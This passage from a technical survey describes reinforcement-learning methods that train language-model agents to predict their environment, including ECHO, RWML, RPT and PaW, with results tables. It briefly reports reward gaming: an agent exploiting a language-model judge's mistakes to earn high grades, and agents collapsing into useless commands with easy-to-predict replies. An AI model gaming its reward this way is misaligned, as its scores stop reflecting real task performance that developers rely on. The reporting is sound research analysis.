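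Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 8,770 terminal tasks, with a reward of 1 for passing a task's tests. One had already learned from about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on 100 held-out tasks of the same kind and on the harder TerminalBench-2.0.

| Starting model | Held-out, start | Held-out, GRPO | Held-out, ECHO | TerminalBench, start | TerminalBench, GRPO | TerminalBench, ECHO |
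|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 34.2 | 54.9 | 63.7 | 1.57 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3 8B with demonstrations | 38.5 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 5.62 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3 14B | 35.3 | 60.3 | 65.0 | 4.27 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

ECHO roughly doubled the TerminalBench scores of the two models without demonstrations, but from a very low level. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 12 successes to 23 and the 14-billion-parameter model from 23 to 48. The model with demonstrations gained one success. The held-out results are more convincing because ECHO beat GRPO by 4.7 to 9.6 points for all three models.

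The researchers also tested the models as predictors, using 2,168 transcripts from a stronger model so that none of the tested models had chosen the commands. On the held-out tasks, ECHO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's cross-entropy on terminal output from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token. On two less familiar sets of tasks, cross-entropy fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. GRPO alone barely changed these figures, although it raised success on the held-out tasks by about 20 points. An agent can evidently learn to choose much better commands without getting better at predicting their effects, as one would expect if reward requires only value equivalence. The researchers measured predictions rather than activations, so these results don't show how the models' internal representations changed.

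The weight λ has to be small. Values between 0.01 and 0.05 worked, but at 0.1 the agents stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, the agents in some runs collapsed into issuing useless commands whose replies were easy to predict. This presumably happened through the parameters that prediction and action share, because the gradient of L_env treats the commands as given and so doesn't directly reward choosing ones with predictable replies.

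In another experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues took their best 8-billion-parameter model, switched off the reward and trained it further only to predict the environment's replies. Success rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks. After the researchers removed attempts with malformed commands, it also rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 on another unfamiliar set, but fell by 3.9 on a fourth. These are the best changes at any point in the extra training, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. The researchers suspect that prediction helps most where replies point directly to the next step, as Python's error messages do.

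### Rewarding accurate predictions

One can reward the model for predicting the next state correctly instead of adding a likelihood term. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained separate world models this way with GRPO. Each model reads a state and an action, generates a group of predictions, and receives a reward for each based on how well it matches the actual next state.

In text games, the reward was 1 if the whole prediction was exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, brought its accuracy to 32.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 57.0%, and a reward tailored to the games raised it to 63.2%, close to GPT-4's 64.8%. Most of the gain came from actions that didn't change the game state. With the exact-match reward, accuracy on these actions rose from 38.9% to 73.6%, but accuracy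 on actions that changed the state rose only from 24.2% to 33.1%. The overall scores imply that the state stayed the same in about 59% of test cases, so a program that always copied the previous state would predict the state correctly about as often as the trained model.

For web pages, Wu and colleagues rewarded the model based on its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that were correct with the share of real changes it predicted. The average F1 score rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. When a web agent used the model to compare possible actions, its success rate rose from 12.1% to 14.3%.

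In these comparisons, reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood used different data. The SFT stage imitated another model's responses, and reinforcement learning then started from the resulting model, with access to the true next states. The video experiments are closer to a fair comparison. Their starting model had learned by maximum likelihood from recordings of a robot arm, and it repeated frames in 48.6% of its longer predictions. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning reduced this to 9.9% and lowered a measure of perceptual error from 14.8 to 13.4. Another 150,000 steps of likelihood training reduced that error only to 14.5.

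*RLVR-World* keeps the world model separate from the agent. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (RWML, 2026) trains the agent itself, before it receives any reward for completing tasks. The agent reasons about the effect of an action and then describes the next state. A separate embedding model turns the description and the real next state into vectors, and the reward is 1 if the vectors are close enough, so different wordings of the same fact can earn the same reward. The paper compares RWML with SFT on the same next states in ALFWorld, a household text game, and τ²-Bench, a customer service simulation. The table gives success rates in percent.

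| Training on next states | ALFWorld | ALFWorld after task RL | τ²-Bench | τ²-Bench after task RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 81.0 | 31.9 | 38.0 |
| SFT | 2.8 | 80.4 | 27.9 | 40.3 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 87.9 | 38.8 | 43.7 |

RWML also caused less forgetting than SFT. After training on ALFWorld, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 2.4 points with RWML and by 10.1 with SFT. But the SFT model wrote the next state directly, while the RWML model reasoned first and learned from its own attempts, so the difference cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

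RWML's gains probably did not come from practice with the format. In a control experiment that rewarded only the format of the prediction, ALFWorld success was 15.1%, barely above the untrained agent's 13.0%. Success also depended on the judge, falling to 3.6% when a large language model graded the predictions on a continuous scale instead. The agent sometimes earned high grades by exploiting this judge's mistakes.

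### How scoring rules shape a forecast

Both methods use reinforcement learning to train models to predict, but what the model learns about uncertainty depends on the reward. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best possible average score, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse average.

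The log score of a forecast q is log q(x), where x is the outcome. Its average falls short of the maximum by exactly KL(P || q), so it is strictly proper, and maximising it is maximum likelihood. The Brier score, which is also strictly proper, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. With an exact-match reward, the model has to name an outcome. If it names x with probability q(x), its average reward is

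Σₓ P(x) q(x)

This is a weighted average of the true probabilities, so, as in the coin example, the model does best by putting all its weight on the largest one. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6:

| Probability the model gives the event | Log score | Brier score (lower is better) | Exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.673 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | −0.984 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
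| 1 | −∞ | 0.40 | 0.60 |

When one of two outcomes has a 60% chance of occurring, a model trained with an exact-match reward receives an average reward of 0.52 if it samples at the true odds and 0.60 if it always names the likelier outcome. Reinforcement learning with this reward therefore trains the model to hide its uncertainty, while reinforcement learning with a log-score reward would train it to report the true odds.

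RWML's reward has the same property in a softer form. The average reward for a description is the probability that the real next state falls close enough to it, so the agent does best by always giving the description for which that probability is highest. If a customer might accept or refuse an offer, the agent has no reason to predict the less likely reply. Wu and colleagues' video models show a similar narrowing. One prediction from the trained model was better than the best of five from the starting model, but when each model made around 100 predictions, the starting model's best was better. Models also generally did best on the measure of image quality used as their reward.

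Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement pre-training (RPT), which applies an exact-match reward to ordinary text. The model reasons at length about what comes next, then predicts a continuation, and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text. They applied RPT to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested next-token prediction in mathematical text. Before RPT, the model predicted 41.6% of the easiest set of tokens and 20.4% of the hardest correctly when it did not reason, but scored below 4% when it did. After RPT, it reasoned before predicting and scored 45.1% on the easiest set and 23.8% on the hardest.

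Accuracy depends only on the model's top choice, so these results don't show whether RPT gives a better distribution. Dong and colleagues also left out tokens that a small model could easily predict. This saves computing power but concentrates training on positions where several continuations are plausible, which is where an exact-match reward and the log score differ most.

RPT provided a good starting point for further reinforcement learning, after which the RPT model scored 58.3% on questions with checkable answers, compared with 52.7% for the original model. A third model, which had first continued ordinary next-token training on the same text, scored only 13.0%. The next-token training had already lowered its score from 51.2% to 10.7%, probably because the text contained finished solutions without the long reasoning the model relied on. Its low final score therefore reflects the loss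 of its earlier reasoning behavior more than the value of next-token prediction.

RLP, a method that Nvidia researchers proposed in 2025, also has a model reason before predicting ordinary text, but it rewards the reasoning with a difference in log scores:

r = log q(x | context, reasoning) − log q̄(x | context)

Here x is the real next token and q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If reasoning raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the copy already gives the event in the table its true probability of 0.6, reasoning that pushes the forecast to 0.9 gets an average reward of −0.31, so the reward discourages overconfidence. The model reasons before seeing the real token, so for a fixed copy, forecasting the true distribution still maximizes the average reward.

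Rewards for answering questions can include calibration too, but simply adding a proper score isn't always safe. *Beyond Binary Rewards* has the model state its confidence c along with its answer and subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²]

The best confidence is c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's actual chance. If the log score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn at most 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The model would then do better with the wrong answer, because the log score's penalty for uncertainty can outweigh the reward of 1 for a correct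 answer.

### What to predict

ECHO trains the model to predict everything the terminal returns. Whether this is a good target depends partly on the environment. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) reports that predicting the full next state works well when states are short and structured, with about 99% accuracy per step in ALFWorld. A web page may be thousands of tokens long, and one click changes only a few of them, so many web models predict only the change. The survey also cites evidence that descriptions of changes become unreliable sooner than full-state predictions when an agent plans many steps ahead.

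Several groups have since argued that agents should predict only what bears on their decisions. This is the capacity objection to likelihood, applied to agents, since product codes and random strings can account for much of a cross-entropy loss. The table compares agents trained on task reward alone, agents also trained to predict observations by cross-entropy, and agents trained with each group's alternative. Agents in the cross-entropy column predicted full observations, except in the last row, where they predicted summaries of them.

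| Study | Model and task | Reward only | Cross-entropy on observations | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, ALFWorld | 70.0 | 68.5 | 77.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, WebShop | 60.6 | 57.2 | 68.6 |
| Ran and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, multi-step questions | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| Ran and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, multi-step questions | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
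| Ran and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, WebShop | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, ALFWorld | 74.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, WebShop | 59.4 | 67.2 | 73.4 |

The alternatives did better in every comparison, but they change ordinary observation prediction in different ways. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) mainly changes the loss. Its method, PaW, replaces −log q(x) for each token with 1 − q(x), and ignores any token the model already gives a probability above 0.2. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the gradient is about 100 times weaker than with cross-entropy, so unpredictable strings have little influence. PaW also restricts prediction to the steps where the agent was least sure what to do, but the cross-entropy version in the table appears to keep that restriction.

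Without the cut-off, PaW's average loss would be 1 − Σₓ P(x) q(x), which is one minus the exact-match reward. PaW is thus a supervised method with an improper scoring rule. The cut-off reduces this problem, because the model stops updating on the 60% event once it gives both outcomes more than 0.2. But even with the cut-off, if a token has ten equally likely values, a truthful forecast has an average loss of 0.9, while one that spreads its probability evenly over four of them has a loss of 0.6.

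Lu and colleagues' comparison with cross-entropy is not a fair test of ECHO, because PaW and ECHO weight the prediction loss differently. PaW weights it by how far an agent's average reward falls short of the maximum, so the weight is close to 1 when the agent mostly fails. ECHO uses a weight of 0.05, and its agents did worse at 0.1. Cross-entropy may have done badly in PaW because its weight was too high.

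Another control by Lu and colleagues gives stronger evidence that agents benefit from learning the effects of their actions. Success on ALFWorld was 69.8% with random tokens as targets, 72.2% with actions paired with the wrong observations, and 77.9% with the correct pairing. Most of the gain therefore required the correct pairing. The largest improvement was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model rarely earned any reward and reached only 4.0% with GRPO, but it reached 62.2% with PaW. Predicting observations provided a training signal until the model's first successes.

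In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) split each observation into sentences or blocks of a web page. They score each piece by how probable the agent's actual next response would be if the agent had seen only that piece. The agent learns to predict only the pieces that score well above average. This method beat both ECHO and training on reward alone in all 12 further comparisons across models and reinforcement learning algorithms. ECHO beat reward alone in seven.

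All 12 comparisons involved searching an encyclopaedia, so the observations were retrieved passages. Predicting a passage word for word depends largely on memory, while terminal output follows much more closely from the command. ECHO's mixed results on these questions therefore don't contradict its success in the terminal. The selection method can also miss important observations, because it measures relevance by the agent's current behaviour. If the agent wrongly ignores a warning, the warning does little to explain its next response and will probably be excluded from the training targets.

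In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by having the agent identify what it needs to know. Before acting, the agent lists three beliefs about the environment and three open questions. The method then searches other transcripts for evidence, and a larger model uses that evidence to write a short account of the relevant dynamics. The agent learns to produce these accounts before reinforcement learning begins. A majority of three language-model judges found the accounts factually supported in 80% of sampled cases, and people did so in 70% of a smaller sample. The agent's success rate therefore improves even though some of what it learns about its environment is wrong.

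In Cai and colleagues' experiments, as in the tests of RWML, fine-tuning on raw next observations greatly reduced performance before reinforcement learning. After a short imitation stage, the success rate on ALFWorld was 3.1%, compared with 12.0% without the prediction stage. After reinforcement learning, however, the agent with the prediction stage did slightly better, at 76.8% against 74.0%. A model that has just been trained to write observations may need retraining to write actions, so its score before reinforcement learning is not a reliable measure of what it has learned about the environment.

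Of these studies, only the one by Shrivastava and colleagues measured prediction error on another agent's transcripts. The others mainly show that training agents to predict selected targets makes them more successful, not that it gives them more complete or coherent world models.

### World-model quality before reinforcement learning

Rubik's Cubes allow a more direct test, because researchers know the exact state after every move. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce the moves that solve scrambled 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 cubes. Some networks learned only from optimal solutions, some first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves, and others learned to predict colours and moves together. All then had the same reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving the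 cube.

The table shows the percentage of 3×3×3 cubes that the networks solved within three moves of the shortest solution, averaged over five runs.

| Training before GRPO | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7 | 16.9 | 2.2 |
| Colours, then moves | 23.5 | 27.9 | 4.4 |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7 | 29.6 | 3.9 |

Networks trained on colours started reinforcement learning at a higher level and gained more from it. Extra data can't fully explain this, because the networks that learned both tasks together trained on the same solutions as those that learned only moves. But the networks trained on colours received the correct colours as labels, which ordinary next-token prediction doesn't provide.

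Linear probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from the networks trained on colours than from the others. Gupta and colleagues also replaced the state encoded in the activations with another cube's state. The networks trained on colours more often switched to a move that suited the substituted cube, so they relied more on the state the probes had found.

The researchers measured how the gain from GRPO relates to the quality of the world model by varying only the amount of colour training across 41 networks per cube size. The correlation between probe accuracy and the gain was 0.80 for the smaller cube but only 0.35 for the larger. Excluding the networks with the least accurate probes raised it to 0.94 and 0.84. On the smaller cube, the excluded networks could solve almost nothing, so they rarely received a reward to learn from. On the larger cube, they could solve only some easy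 positions, which left them plenty of room to improve.

More colour training might improve a network in ways that a probe doesn't measure, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the better internal representation of the cube caused the larger gain. The correlation and the activation edits together are still the most direct evidence so far that an accurate world model helps reinforcement learning, but they come from one kind of puzzle with deterministic moves and known states.

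When colour training and training on solutions had to share a fixed set of data, the best split at the longest training length gave colour training only about an eighth of the data. A larger share left the networks with too few solutions to learn from.

### Learning rare methods, then using them

The cube experiments added a separate objective for learning states, but ordinary next-token prediction can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning if its data include a few examples of a method that works. Nikolaos Tsilivis, Eran Malach and colleagues explain why in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), using the parity problem, in which the model must determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

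Parity is hard to learn from questions and answers alone, because knowing all but one bit gives no information about the answer. It becomes easy if the model writes down the running parity after each bit, since each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Suppose the strings have 20 bits, and 5% of the training examples show these steps while the rest give only the answer. A model trained by maximum likelihood can learn the steps, but it also learns that people rarely write them. It answers directly 95% of the time, and those answers are right only half the time, so its overall accuracy is 52.5%.

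Much longer likelihood training might eventually teach the model to compute parity directly, but it doesn't encourage writing out the steps, whereas reinforcement learning does. Suppose each round restricts the model to its correct responses and keeps their relative probabilities. All the step-by-step responses remain, but only half the direct ones do, so the odds of a step-by-step response double each round. They rise from 1:19 to 32:19 after five rounds and 1,024:19 after ten, when accuracy exceeds 99%.

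Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear model, this combination learns parity efficiently unless the share of step-by-step examples is exponentially small in the number of bits. In experiments, transformers' responses grew longer during reinforcement learning as they came to use the steps. Llama models trained on mixtures of short and long mathematical solutions behaved similarly.

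In this account, coverage matters because it keeps a rare method among the model's outputs until reinforcement learning can reward it. If the model had not learned to imitate the 5% of examples with steps, there would have been nothing useful to reinforce. The model learns how each bit changes the parity through prediction, and reinforcement learning makes it use that knowledge.
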